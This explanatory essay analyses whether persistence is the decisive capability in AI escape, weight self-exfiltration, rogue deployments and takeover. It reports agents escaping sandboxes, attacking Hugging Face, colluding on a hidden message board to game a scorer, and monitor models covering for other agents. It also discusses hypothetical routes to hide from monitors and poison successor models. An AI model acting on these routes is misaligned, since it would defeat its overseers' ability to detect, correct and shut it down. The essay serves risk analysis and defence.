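# Is persistence the decisive capability in AI escape and self-exfiltration?

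## What persistence means, and the threat models it belongs to

In computer security, persistence is an intruder's ability to keep access to a system after an event that should have ended the intrusion, such as a restart, a password change or a clean-up. Specialists have mostly applied the term to human attackers and their malware, but it now also figures in a dispute about AI systems that escape the environments their developers confine them to. Some escapes are contained incidents, unauthorised acts that the operators can end and clean up with the means they have. The feared outcome is a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. On one view, a contained incident becomes a loss of control once the system can persist.

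Suppose an agent leaves its test environment on Monday, and on Tuesday the operators restart every machine it was using. The restart stops the agent's program, but a file it wrote to a shared server may remain, and so may an account it opened at another company. The model behind the agent almost certainly remains too, because the developer keeps it and will probably run it again. Which of these remnants matter depends on what an agent consists of.

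### The parts of an agent

A language model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. By itself, the model only turns text into more text. To make an agent, developers add an ordinary program called a harness, which sends the model a description of the task, carries out whatever action the reply calls for, and sends back the result. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes this as a loop of ask, act and report, which can run for days.

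The model normally retains nothing between calls. It seems to remember because the harness sends it a transcript each time. The transcript has a maximum length, so agents on long jobs often write notes to files. When the session ends, the harness stops using the transcript. A new session starts with the same weights and an empty transcript, unless a person or program supplies the old notes.

The parts of an AI agent usually sit on different machines. The weights are on servers with specialised chips, while the agent's commands take effect in a sandbox, a computing environment with barriers meant to keep mistakes or misbehaviour inside from doing damage outside. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on those events describes the sandbox it was using. Each run got its own container, a walled-off portion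 of a machine with a command line, a browser and a package installer. The company controlled the network boundary separately from the container.

A breakout occurs when an AI system reaches systems or networks outside the environment it was confined to. Usually the weights stay where they are, and only the effects of the agent's commands cross the barrier. If the operators then stop the harness, no further commands arrive, and only what earlier commands started keeps running.

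Containers of this sort are often ephemeral infrastructure, which operators destroy after a short time or a single job. Under a related practice called immutable infrastructure, nobody changes a machine in place, and operators instead replace it from a trusted image. But even a container that runs for ten minutes tends to need something from outside, such as software packages, and the server that supplies them runs much longer. Shared state is storage that outlasts a single run and that other runs can read, such as a cache, a package repository or a memory file.

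An intruder can also copy credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a computer system. A copied credential can generally be used from another machine until it expires or its issuer revokes it, even if the machine it was copied from is restarted.

### Persistence and tenacity

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques grouped by the aim they serve. One of these aims, or "tactics", is persistence, which covers the techniques adversaries use to "keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". These include installing programs that start whenever the machine does, and creating or altering accounts. MITRE points out that an attacker with such an account may not need any tool on the machine. A clean-up that looks only for malicious software can therefore leave the attacker's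 access in place.

This definition assumes that the attacker is somewhere else. Restarting the victim's server disconnects a human intruder but doesn't harm them. An AI agent can stop existing as well as lose access, and either can happen without the other. An account may survive with no agent left to use it, or a copy of the model may survive with no way back into the system it came from. So for AI systems, persistence has to mean either continuing to exist or keeping access, after a restart, the end of a session, a clean-up or an attempted shutdown.

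AI developers also use "persistence" to mean working at a task without giving up, which is better called tenacity. OpenAI's section headed "Persistence is valuable, but can amplify misalignment" is entirely about tenacity. The company also means tenacity when it describes the main model in the incident as "highly persistent and diligent in its work", as quoted by CyberScoop. But when OpenAI describes a "persistent" user account that an agent created on an internal server, it is using the word in the security sense. A reader who misses the switch could think that OpenAI had trained a model to survive shutdown, which is not what the company describes.

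Tenacity and persistence are still connected. The test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever answered correctly in OpenAI's internal evaluations. Those 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on a shared server. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and end up on the board. An agent that won't drop an impossible task tries more things, and some of them leave something behind. But each trait can occur without the other. An agent can work for three days and leave nothing once its container is gone, and a trivial program with no tenacity can persist by starting at every reboot.

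### Six things that can last

At least six different things might have lasted after the agent got out on Monday, and defenders would need a different action to end each one. The question "Did it survive?" is too coarse to distinguish them.

| What lasts | What it consists of | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A running process | The harness, or another program that the agent started | Stopping the program or restarting the machine, provided nothing there starts it again |
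| Stored notes or memory | Text and files in shared state, where later runs can find them | Deleting or resetting the storage, including any copies and backups |
| Access | Accounts, passwords, keys and tokens | Revoking the credentials and closing the accounts, at every organisation concerned |
| A copy of the weights | The model's files on hardware that the developer does not control | Finding every copy, then erasing it or seizing the machine |
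| A population of copies | Working copies on many machines, able to replace one another | Removing copies faster than new ones appear, or cutting off the hardware they need |
| A habit learned in training | A tendency that the weights themselves encode | Retraining the model, or withdrawing it in favour of a version without the habit |

Tuesday's restart deals only with the process, and it may not do even that if the agent arranged for something to start the process again. Malware or an agent that survives this way on a particular machine has host persistence. A set of copies has population persistence if it survives as a whole while defenders remove individual members. A population can persist even if every copy in it is fragile, as long as replacements arrive quickly enough. Defenders who wipe a machine permanently end host persistence on that machine, but they may barely reduce a population.

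The rows also differ in who has to act. An operator can stop a process without anyone's help. Revoking access may take the cooperation of every company whose credentials leaked, and recovering a copy of the weights may take a court order or a foreign police force. Notes are easy to delete once somebody knows where they are, but until then, agents that had no part in writing them can use them. A note becomes dangerous only when a later run reads it and acts on it, and a developer that runs the same model many thousands of times will soon start another run.

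One could reasonably refuse to call the habit persistence, since no particular agent keeps a foothold through it. It belongs in the table because operators who delete every file and revoke every credential, then run the same model on the same sort of task, may see the same behaviour again. OpenAI found that in rare cases during training its agents had learned to communicate through improvised channels, and that the training then reinforced this. The company thinks this likely made the message board a more obvious idea later. An investigator who finds a recurrence therefore has to work out whether something survived the clean-up or the model repeated the behaviour without it.

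### Breaking in, breaking out, escape and the rogue insider

How much persistence matters depends on what the agent is doing. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026), written for a general audience, separates four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut judges that the first two have already happened, using the Hugging Face attack as the running example, and that the other two remain hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

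Breaking in is unauthorised access to somebody's system, by technical means or by trickery. Cybercriminals do this every day. Sourbut says it costs the world trillions of dollars a year but is largely manageable, because defenders find and patch many weaknesses as soon as attackers find them. Persistence has its ordinary security meaning here. It can help an intruder but isn't always necessary, since a thief who copies a database in ten minutes has no need to come back. It can also arise on machines the agent never touched. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to trick people into putting malware into an open-source software project. Had they succeeded, the malware could have stayed in the project long after the test run ended and reached the computers of everyone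 who installed it.

Breaking in and breaking out are separate acts, though people often confuse them, partly because the agents in the Hugging Face attack did both. An agent with permitted internet access can break into a company without leaving its sandbox, and an agent that escapes its sandbox may only read a public web page. An agent has broken out if its commands take effect outside the sandbox, even if nothing stays there.

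Full escape, as people usually imagine it, includes self-exfiltration, in which the AI system copies its own weights to machines that its developer does not control. The developer can then switch off its own servers without switching off the copy. Persistence seems most nearly built into this threat model, but a stolen file on a disk does nothing until someone or something runs it, and running a large model takes expensive hardware. This is why researchers are interested in autonomous replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself without human help. Test suites such as RepliBench break this ability down into component skills. A system that could replicate this way and keep finding hardware could reach population persistence.

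The remaining threat is a rogue deployment, a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, either inside or outside the developer's own systems. Among the four types, Sourbut's "insider infiltration" is the closest match. The term "rogue deployment" comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which defines it more broadly as any deployment of a model without the developer's safety measures. That definition also covers a stolen model that a human thief runs in a private data centre, and a model run by an employee who skips the safety steps out of laziness.

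Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, based the concept of a rogue deployment on a contrast in difficulty. Unless an AI is vastly more capable than people, causing a catastrophe will take a great many actions to amass enough money, weapons or influence, and safety measures could catch any of them. Launching a rogue deployment may be very simple for a model that already works on a machine holding its own weights; twenty lines of code might be enough. After that, the safety measures no longer apply, so the AI can do the long, hard part unchecked. A catastrophe can also happen with every safety measure in place throughout, for instance if a model subtly corrupts the research meant to make its successors safe. In that case the system persists because its owners keep running it, so it doesn't need to survive a shutdown.

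A rogue deployment may be external, on hardware the developer does not control, or internal, in the developer's own data centre. Redwood Research argues that external deployments might be easier to prevent, since weights are large files and a company can cap how much data leaves its data centre. Internal ones might be much harder to prevent where AI systems do research with direct access to weights and chips. Once a deployment exists, however, an internal one is easier to stop, because the developer knows where its own data centre is and can, at great expense, shut down or even destroy all of it. The developer cannot do this to a copy on unknown servers abroad. Shutting down an internal deployment still requires the developer to know that it exists, and managers to be willing to halt their own business over a suspicion.

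Rogue deployments vary enormously in computing power, and Redwood Research thinks many plausible catastrophes begin with a tiny one, such as ten AI chips running for a single hour. That would be enough for thousands of unmonitored actions, which the AI could use to look for a way to set up a longer-lasting deployment. On this view, an hour-long deployment is dangerous mainly because the AI could use it to gain persistence. A developer that reliably ended every such deployment within the hour, and left the AI nothing to build on, would have blocked that particular route.

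The idea has since moved from blog posts into practice. Wiblin describes a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, for which a specialist spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining being an evil version of its model Claude and looking for a way to launch a rogue deployment unnoticed. The robustness of a rogue deployment is how much investigation and shutdown effort it would survive. This is separate from the ability to launch one, and it is what "persistence" means in this setting.

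### Four meanings of "decisive"

People who disagree about whether persistence is decisive often mean different things by the word. It has at least four meanings here, and different evidence bears on each.

Calling persistence decisive may mean that it is necessary, so that the bad outcome does not happen without it. For loss of control this is close to true by definition, because a system that has stopped for good is no longer acting outside anyone's control. For serious harm the claim is much stronger, and a single example of great damage done in an afternoon would refute it. The answer therefore depends on which outcome is meant, and this is not always clear. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), places three incidents from the summer of 2026 at Level 2 of a graded "Loss of Control Risk Schema". Evidently an incident can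 be rated on that scale while the operators are still able to regain control, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face case.

Or it may mean that persistence is sufficient, so that a system that can last will eventually gain whatever else it needs. Taken literally, this is false, since a forgotten server account may persist for years without anyone using it. A more careful version holds only that a robust population of capable copies would sooner or later find the money, hardware and opportunities it lacked at the start. A list of what survived a restart could not establish this, because the claim is about what happens when a capable system has time.

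Many arguments about AI capabilities use "decisive" in a third sense, to mean the hardest step, the one where attempts fail. If models break out readily and then lose everything at the first clean-up, persistence is the bottleneck, and a model that overcomes it should cause more alarm than one that finds another way out of a sandbox. Testers can measure where attempts fail, but the hardest step for one generation of models may be routine for the next. In Redwood Research's contrast, the difficulty comes late, in causing a catastrophe after the rogue deployment is running.

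A security team has to decide where to spend its budget, and the best place may not be the step that is hardest for the AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has a 50% chance of breaking out, a 10% chance of persisting once it is out, and a 50% chance of causing a loss of control once it persists. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.5%. Persistence is the hardest step, but halving any one of the three figures halves the total to 1.25%. The team should therefore start with whichever figure is cheapest to halve, which could well be the chance of breakout. It should also check for routes to harm that skip persistence, because money spent on clean-up does nothing about those.

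## The view that persistence is the decisive step

The strongest argument that persistence is decisive is that it gives a capable AI system time. A system that survives each clean-up can keep what it has gained and wait for what it still lacks, such as a better model, a careless administrator or more computing power, while one that loses everything has to start again, however clever its last attempt was. This argument is close to the careful version of the claim that persistence is sufficient.

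### One requirement among several

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes persistence among the conditions for loss of control, without ranking it above the others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They discuss how an AI system might undermine oversight and carry out long plans, then add that "capabilities related to persistence would also be required" for it to keep operating while people tried to shut it down. Such a system might copy its code and weights to new hardware, or have offensive abilities that deter or prevent others from regaining control. These offensive abilities go beyond what security specialists normally call persistence, because the system would survive by stopping its opponents rather than hiding from or outnumbering them.

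Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant capabilities in a table: agentic capabilities, deception, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Persistence is not listed separately, and the closest entry is autonomous replication and adaptation, which covers creating or maintaining copies or variants of the system. Experts disagree on which combination would be enough, but Bengio and colleagues expect that a system would need to use several of these capabilities together, over a long period and in the real world. It would also need a tendency to use them against human control and a deployment that gave it the access and permissions to do so.

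So the report supports the claim that persistence is necessary for a severe loss of control, but it gives no reason to call persistence more decisive than other capabilities such as oversight evasion, whose absence might prevent the outcome just as well. According to the report, as of February 2026 AI systems had shown persistence only in certain laboratory settings, and those demonstrations fell far short of robust persistence. Long-term autonomous operation was also not yet feasible, according to the report, because agents lost track of longer tasks. Five months later, agents at OpenAI kept joint projects going for days, so the report's assessment of persistence may also be out of date.

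### Cotra's route from a foothold to control

Ajeya Cotra, who studies loss-of-control threats at METR, goes further. She was one of three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. She made her argument in a blog post in late August 2026, then at greater length in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra*.

Cotra's argument starts with agents that wanted help with their tasks, a motive that has little to do with survival. Each agent in the July test had a task and a fixed budget, and many of the tasks were impossible. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents lacked the permissions to launch more agents. Cotra thinks that if one of them had found an easy way to do so, it would probably have told the others, and they would have started a rogue deployment. Agents with an ordinary employee's permissions might be able to start new agents with prompts of their own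 and the monitoring turned off, and have them help the first group cheat. Nobody would know about the new agents, because no human had launched them.

The deployment could be small. Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents using a small fraction of the company's computing power. They would not need to do anything dramatic at first, because new models arrive every few weeks. The rogue agents could contact each new model and tell it how to join them. If they had broken further into the company's systems, they could tamper with the training data so that the next model was loyal to them from the start. Better models would make the deployment larger, harder to find and in a stronger position when the next model arrived.

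Meanwhile, the company would be handing more and more of its research and operations to AI systems because that is the fastest way to work. The rogue agents could compromise its security and monitoring, and eventually control both the company and the development of later models. Cotra suggests that governments and armed forces might depend on those models by then, which could turn control of the company into hard power.

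This sequence does not require the weights to leave the developer's computers. *On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that in the July incident the weights kept running on OpenAI's own computers. Cotra considers internal deployments the most likely to grow into a full takeover, partly because so much hardware is already there. She also sees possible motives for external deployments. Agents that could not copy their own weights might still set up an open-source model elsewhere and prompt it to help them.

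Persistence matters most in the middle of the scenario. If operators remove a thousand rogue agents after a week, those agents gain nothing from a new model that arrives in the third week. If the agents are still there, or have left something that the new model will find and act on, they gain from progress that the company is paying for. Cotra speaks of "maintaining a presence and waiting it out", and the waiting distinguishes this scenario from an ordinary break-in.

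Cotra's forecast covers only the beginning of the sequence. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her expectation that frontier agents "will likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months", or by about the end of February 2027. The same post describes the incident as "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and some readers took the two remarks together as a prediction of takeover within half a year. On 30 August, Cotra explained that the six months apply to agents being able to set up a covert, lasting deployment. She calls it plausible that such a deployment would then spiral into a takeover, but puts no date on that. The 50% is her impression of how far the incident had moved beyond the test-cheating known six months earlier, not a probability.

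In the interview, Cotra says agents may already be able to start a rogue deployment, and if not, they probably will be within six months "unless there's a dramatic improvement in the security posture". She says she lacks the expertise and inside knowledge to determine how hard it would be at a given company. Her forecast could also come true without any rogue deployment, since agents able to start one may have no reason to. She thinks they could gain a reason if there is another jump like the last one in the scale of their cooperation and in how ambitious and deceptive they are.

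### Progress that carries over

A second argument for persistence needs no theory about AI companies, only some arithmetic. Suppose that a project has five successive steps, and that an agent has a 20% chance of completing each one in a given session. If nothing carries over between sessions, a single session has to complete all five. The chance of that is 0.2 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.032%, so success takes 3,125 sessions on average. If each session can start from the last completed step, one step takes five sessions on average and the whole project takes about 25. (That allows only one step per session. If a successful session may go straight on to the next step, as it has to in the first case, the average is 21.)

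The figures are invented, but they show how strongly the advantage depends on the length of the project. With ten steps, the project takes an average of almost 9.8 million sessions if nothing carries over and 50 if progress is kept. If each failure leaves behind something useful, an operator who sees agents fail at a long project thousands of times would be wrong to conclude, however reasonably, that it is beyond the agents' ability.

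However, developers run many sessions at once. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the July test, according to Cotra. If 20,000 agents tried the five-step project independently, the chance of at least one finishing it would be about 99.8%. Running many agents can therefore make up for a lack of persistence on a short project. On the ten-step project, the same 20,000 agents would have about a 0.2% chance.

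Persistence lets parallel attempts accumulate progress, and the two together are much more powerful than either alone. If 20 agents work on the same step, each with a 20% chance of completing it, at least one will succeed about 99% of the time. If the agents can read one another's results, the whole group can then move on to the next step. Five such rounds use 100 sessions and finish the five-step project with a probability of about 94%. If 100 isolated sessions each attempted the whole project, the chance that at least one would finish is about 3%.

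Notes in shared state are enough for all of this, so no individual agent has to survive. The July agents worked in much this way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had a cheat for every task within four hours, then spent days working together to get it past the scoring program. In some of those experiments, an agent had to submit its answer, which ended its run, so only the other agents could learn from the result. Operators who checked only for agents that outlived their sessions would have found none and missed the accumulation.

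The arithmetic depends on generous assumptions. It treats every session as an independent attempt, although copies of the same model tend to fail in the same way. If the model cannot do step four, 20,000 attempts and perfect notes will not help, at least until somebody runs a better model. Notes may also be wrong, or go out of date when operators fix the vulnerability that an earlier step relied on.

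Another difficulty with this view is that persistence helps more capable models less. If the chance of completing each step rises from 20% to 40%, the five-step project takes about 98 sessions without carry-over and 12 or 13 with it. Keeping progress between sessions then makes the project about eight times quicker, compared with 125 times quicker at 20%. A sufficiently capable agent would finish the whole project in one session. However, more capable agents may take on longer projects, where accumulated progress matters again. Persistence therefore looks most decisive for projects that are somewhat too long for current models to finish in one session.

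### Remedies that assume a clean slate

For defenders, the case for treating persistence as the dividing line is that it can defeat their remedies. They can stop a program, restart the machine, rebuild it from a clean copy or revoke the credentials. Each remedy works only if the intruder has left some part of the system untouched. Even a full rebuild works only if both the copy and the storage that operators reconnect afterwards are clean. Revocation works only if the operators know which credentials the intruder took and the intruder cannot issue new ones.

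An intruder that has achieved persistence has made at least one of these assumptions false, and the operators may have no way of telling which. Because the rebuilt machine looks exactly as it should, they may reconnect it and close the investigation, which leaves them worse off than if the remedy had visibly failed. Recovery is mostly a matter of effort until the intruder achieves persistence. After that, the operators first have to find what they missed, perhaps using logs that the intruder was able to alter.

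Revocation can also involve many people. After the July attack, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent account activity as a precaution.

Some evidence suggests that organisations would respond too slowly. In April and June 2025, IST ran tabletop exercises in which participants talked through a fast-moving loss of control at a leading AI company. The institute concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. The exercises tested plans and decisions but not how hard it would be to remove an actual agent, and they took place more than a year before OpenAI announced changes to its infrastructure, testing and monitoring.

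Clean-up can also be more robust than the argument from defence suggests. Suppose that in the five-step example operators wipe the shared notes after every ten sessions, without ever learning that the agents are using them. The agents now have to complete all five steps within ten sessions, which they do about 3.3% of the time. The project therefore takes roughly 300 sessions on average instead of 25. That is still far fewer than 3,125, but routine wiping has made the project about twelve times slower without any need for detection, provided that the wipe reaches the place where the notes are stored.

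### Staying unnoticed

Cotra's deployment has to stay hidden as well as last, and the longer it runs, the more chances the company has to find it. If a company has, for example, a 5% chance of finding a hidden deployment in any given week, the deployment has about a 26% chance of lasting six months and a 7% chance of lasting a year. Waiting favours the defenders if the weekly chance stays the same. To benefit from waiting, the rogue agents would have to lower that chance over time, by learning what the monitors look for or interfering with the monitors themselves.

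Cotra thinks a slower rogue deployment could still go unnoticed. She grants that more time gives people more opportunities to notice, but says it is "not obvious" that a deployment gets caught if the process takes twice as long. Her main reason is that companies already hand large amounts of work to agents that make strange mistakes, so an investigator who noticed one more odd error would probably put it down to sloppiness. The investigator may also be relying on AI to read the records, as Cotra's own team did when it had an OpenAI model go through the transcripts. A rogue group of agents could plant instructions for such a model to skip the worst parts.

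A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, which is about the same inquiry, raises a related worry. An employee who handles alerts may be responsible for hundreds or thousands of agents at once and will see only summaries of summaries of their work. Coordination among agents might not be visible in any single transcript. The models writing the summaries might also describe other agents' conduct too favorably, as the investigators saw in at least one case.

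The record so far is more encouraging for defenders. A later group of agents gained administrator access at OpenAI, but their activity was so noisy that the security team noticed and shut them down quickly. According to a Meetup notice for a talk by a METR researcher, METR's assessment of four companies in February and March 2026 found that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not avoid human detection indefinitely.

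Whether the agents' noisiness is reassuring depends on its cause. If they were bad at predicting how people would react, detection may remain easy for a while. Cotra suspects a more accidental cause. The agents had read that a scoring program would check their transcripts, so they worked hard at fooling the program and barely thought about humans. The same models can talk sensibly about what people notice and want. If the agents had read that staff would review their work, they might have watched the company's internal messages for signs of suspicion and limited their own activity. Nobody has tested this, and outside researchers could not test it on the main model involved because OpenAI has closed off access to it.

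Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, has pointed out that the public evidence would allow for a lasting deployment inside OpenAI after 12 July. Platformer quotes him as doubting that it happened "because we'd see the fires from space by now". That is a weak reason for doubt if Cotra is right, because the deployment she describes would cause no visible damage for months. But her argument is then hard to test from outside, since a company with patient rogue agents would look the same as a company with none. Only a thorough search with access to the company's systems could distinguish the two, and the period of administrator access fell outside the dates that the investigators could examine.

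### From a lasting deployment to a takeover

Some commenters doubt that such a deployment would lead to the outcome Cotra fears, even if agents established it and kept it hidden. One reader of her post asked how it would do so and listed possible mechanisms, including superhuman persuasion, new weapons, a sudden coup by robots, and an industrial base independent of people. The reader thought most of these would not be available within six months. Cotra's clarification removes the deadline, but her last step still depends on governments and armed forces coming to rely on the compromised systems. They might do so slowly, or keep independent checks. Patel finds the basic story very concerning, but he thinks AI research that improves itself at full speed may not arrive until the 2030s, in which case a hidden deployment would have to go undetected for years.

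The philosopher Boudry questions whether agents would want to wait at all. He accepts that AI systems can pursue complex aims over long periods and that this brings new risks. But he considers these aims short-sighted objectives that people have built in, and he thinks the system has no stake in continuing to exist. Evolved creatures resist death and interference whatever else they are doing, and he sees nothing like that in the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

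This objection applies less to the start of Cotra's story than to the rest. Agents could set up a rogue deployment because more helpers are useful for an unfinished task. It is harder to explain why the deployment would continue after the task ended. Cotra's answer is a kind of evolution, in which the groups that happen to keep themselves going are the ones that remain. That could happen without any agent caring about survival. The July agents provide little evidence either way, because they had only days and worked under budgets that somebody else had set.

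Other commenters emphasise that AI systems only slightly more capable than humans would depend on people to maintain power stations and data centres, and would lose a physical conflict if anyone discovered them. A rational system in that position might decide not to attempt a takeover, but it might equally stay hidden until its position improved. Its dependence on people is therefore a stronger argument against an early, open takeover than against it persisting undetected.

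Time may not improve every deployment's position, though. One participant in an online discussion of rogue agents thinks the world could cut them off from most of the supply of AI chips, and that their situation would worsen as manufacturers became more careful about who received newer chips. Agents running on stolen or rented hardware would then fall further behind the longer they lasted. A deployment inside an AI company avoids this problem as long as the company keeps buying new chips and doesn't know the agents are using them.

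## The view that another step is decisive

Four other steps could each matter more than persistence: adapting to obstacles, getting the weights out, obtaining money and computing power, and avoiding detection. For example, a rogue deployment that cannot obtain new chips falls behind even if nobody ever removes it. Evaluators were already testing several of these steps together in 2023, when the models were far too weak for any of the steps to be an immediate worry.

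### Why replication came with adaptation

The phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" comes from ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR. In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined it as a system's ability to make money, use money or other resources to obtain more computing power, install its own weights and harness on new machines, and improve itself, all without human help. The system must also recognise, without help, when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

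A system that met all four conditions would probably achieve population persistence through income and growth, although persistence is not one of the conditions. Kinniment and colleagues were concerned about what such a system might do with "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies", and thought it would be much harder to put an upper limit on the harm.

The fourth condition matters because the other three, though easy to meet in theory, are hard to meet when something interferes. A program that can copy itself in only one way stops when a hosting company closes its account or a website changes its sign-up page. To keep going while people try to stop it, a system must notice such failures and try something different.

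The team built four agents from the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time and tested them on 12 tasks, all chosen to be easier than real replication. One task was to write a script that would start the agent again whenever its machine restarted, which is the simplest form of host persistence. Others were to set up a Bitcoin wallet, to install an open-source model on a rented server, and to obtain a consenting student's university password with a deceptive email. The agents finished only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, then failed when something went wrong. In the email task, one agent researched a different person with the same name and based its personalised message on that person's work.

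In 2023, then, adaptation looked like the hardest step. Another reason to consider it decisive is that, unlike the other candidates, it improves an agent's chances at every step, including persistence. It differs from tenacity, because an agent can be tenacious without adapting, for example by spending three days repeating an approach that will never work.

Defenders can do little with this conclusion. The ability to notice a failed approach and find another also makes an agent useful for ordinary work, so a developer cannot withhold it and still offer a useful product. Its appearance no longer gives much warning either, since agents at OpenAI already showed it in July 2026, when they spent days finding ways around one obstacle after another. Adaptation may well explain why the danger has grown since 2023, but a security team has to find something else to block.

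### Getting the weights out

The argument for treating weight exfiltration as the decisive step is that once a working copy runs on somebody else's machines, the developer can no longer watch it, limit its permissions, retrain it or switch it off. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first policy for deciding which dangerous capabilities to track, put the ability to self-exfiltrate at its highest risk level because controlling such a model "would be very difficult".

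The weights are also convenient to defend, because a cap on outgoing data is a clearer limit for a company to enforce than most other steps offer.

But Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left the step of getting the weights out of the developer's systems out of their threshold. They wanted to know how dangerous a model would be if somebody had already leaked or stolen its weights, so that it didn't have to take them itself. Thieves could also train a stolen model further to make it better at replicating. For an open-weight model, the step is complete on release because the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A rogue deployment inside the developer's own data centre doesn't need to get the weights out.

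A blog post from March 2026, *Personality self-replicators*, offers a different reply, in which an agent spreads to new machines while the model's weights stay where they are. It concerns agents like those built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that became popular early that year. One such agent differs from another in a small set of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that describe its personality and instructions. The framework is free, and the agent thinks by calling a model, usually through a service that charges for each call. An agent could copy itself by copying its files to another machine and starting the framework there. The copy would then call the same model or a different one.

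Even with notes and a history added, the files would be at most about a millionth the size of a large model's weights, so a limit on outgoing data that would stop the weights would not stop the files. RepliBench, the test suite from the UK's AI Security Institute, had already included this case in 2025, as a later note in the post acknowledges. It used the label "API only", meaning that the agent reaches its model through a provider's interface.

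This kind of agent is easier to copy because it depends more on other people. It needs a hosting company, a model provider and a means of payment, and it can be cut off from any of them. Defenders might also find flaws in the framework that let them disable it. The agent could respond by moving to another host, switching to an open-weight model, or using cryptocurrency. *Personality self-replicators* therefore concludes that shutting it down could be anywhere from simple to very difficult. The worst case is an agent that runs an open-weight model on a network with no central operator.

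The post also describes a kind of evolution. Some copies would alter their files, and the versions that spread best would become the most common, whether or not anyone had intended them to spread. Early action would then be much easier than late action. However, the expected harm is scams, spam, and stolen computing time, which is closer to the harm from computer viruses than to a takeover. According to the post, self-exfiltration remains the more serious threat, because a model able to manage it could probably do much worse.

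So the reply refutes the claim that agents must take the weights with them to spread beyond anyone's control, but not the narrower claim that the worst outcomes outside a developer's premises require a very capable model that no provider can switch off. Such a model could have exfiltrated itself, or somebody could have stolen or published its weights.

### Obtaining money and computing power

The argument that resources are decisive rests on the expense of keeping an agent running. An agent that pays for its model by the call has bills from the first day, and one that runs its own weights has to pay for hardware or steal it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a copy costs $20 a day to run and earns $18. A hundred copies then lose $200 a day, and a stolen reserve of $10,000 lasts 50 days. If each copy earns $22 instead, the hundred copies have a surplus of $200 a day, enough to run ten more.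 The extra $4 a day per copy allows the population to grow instead of dying out, even though its ability to survive a clean-up is the same in both cases.

In 2023 OpenAI made a similar distinction between acquiring something once and surviving at a profit. A model that could rent a server or complete a small freelance job reached only Medium, the second of four risk levels. To reach Critical, the top level, through replication, it had to be able to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction.

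Defenders have an advantage at this step because it passes through companies that already check their customers. *Personality self-replicators* recommends that hosting services look for servers that call model providers unusually often, and that financial firms consider stricter identity checks where they suspect an agent. But an AI developer cannot impose these checks alone, and the checks do little against agents that steal. Kinniment and colleagues counted both cybercrime and freelance work as ways to make money. METR later treated "rogue replication", in which agents gather resources and evade shutdown, as a threat in its own right.

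The argument from money is weakest for rogue deployments inside an AI company, which would need no income as long as nobody noticed them using some of the company's computing power.

### Avoiding detection

Apart from routine maintenance, people revoke credentials and wipe servers only when they have a reason to. An agent that avoids notice may therefore never face the remedies that persistence is meant to overcome. This makes stealth the most direct alternative to persistence as the decisive capability, and it may be more useful to measure for models inside a company.

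Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July comments that irreversible sabotage by AI systems "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. The company can undo most things that it knows about. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the argument about misaligned models starts with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

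After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of models in training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this works, an agent that triggers such an alert would be paused within about an hour of detection. It could still do harm or leave something behind in that hour, but it would have little time to begin the slow accumulation that makes persistence dangerous.

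Stealth matters less once an agent is outside the developer's control. If its copies were spread over many countries, everyone might know about them and still be unable to remove them. But inside one company, hiding is the main way to persist, so stealth and persistence are largely the same step.

### What a chain of steps can show

Each candidate has a good argument, and part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that a loss of control requires an agent to get its weights out, persist through the first clean-up, obtain computing power and then avoid detection for long enough to use it. With invented chances of 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, where each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the whole chain succeeds with a probability of

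0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%.

As in the earlier three-step example, halving any one figure halves the total, here to 0.5%, so the chain alone is not enough to identify a decisive step.

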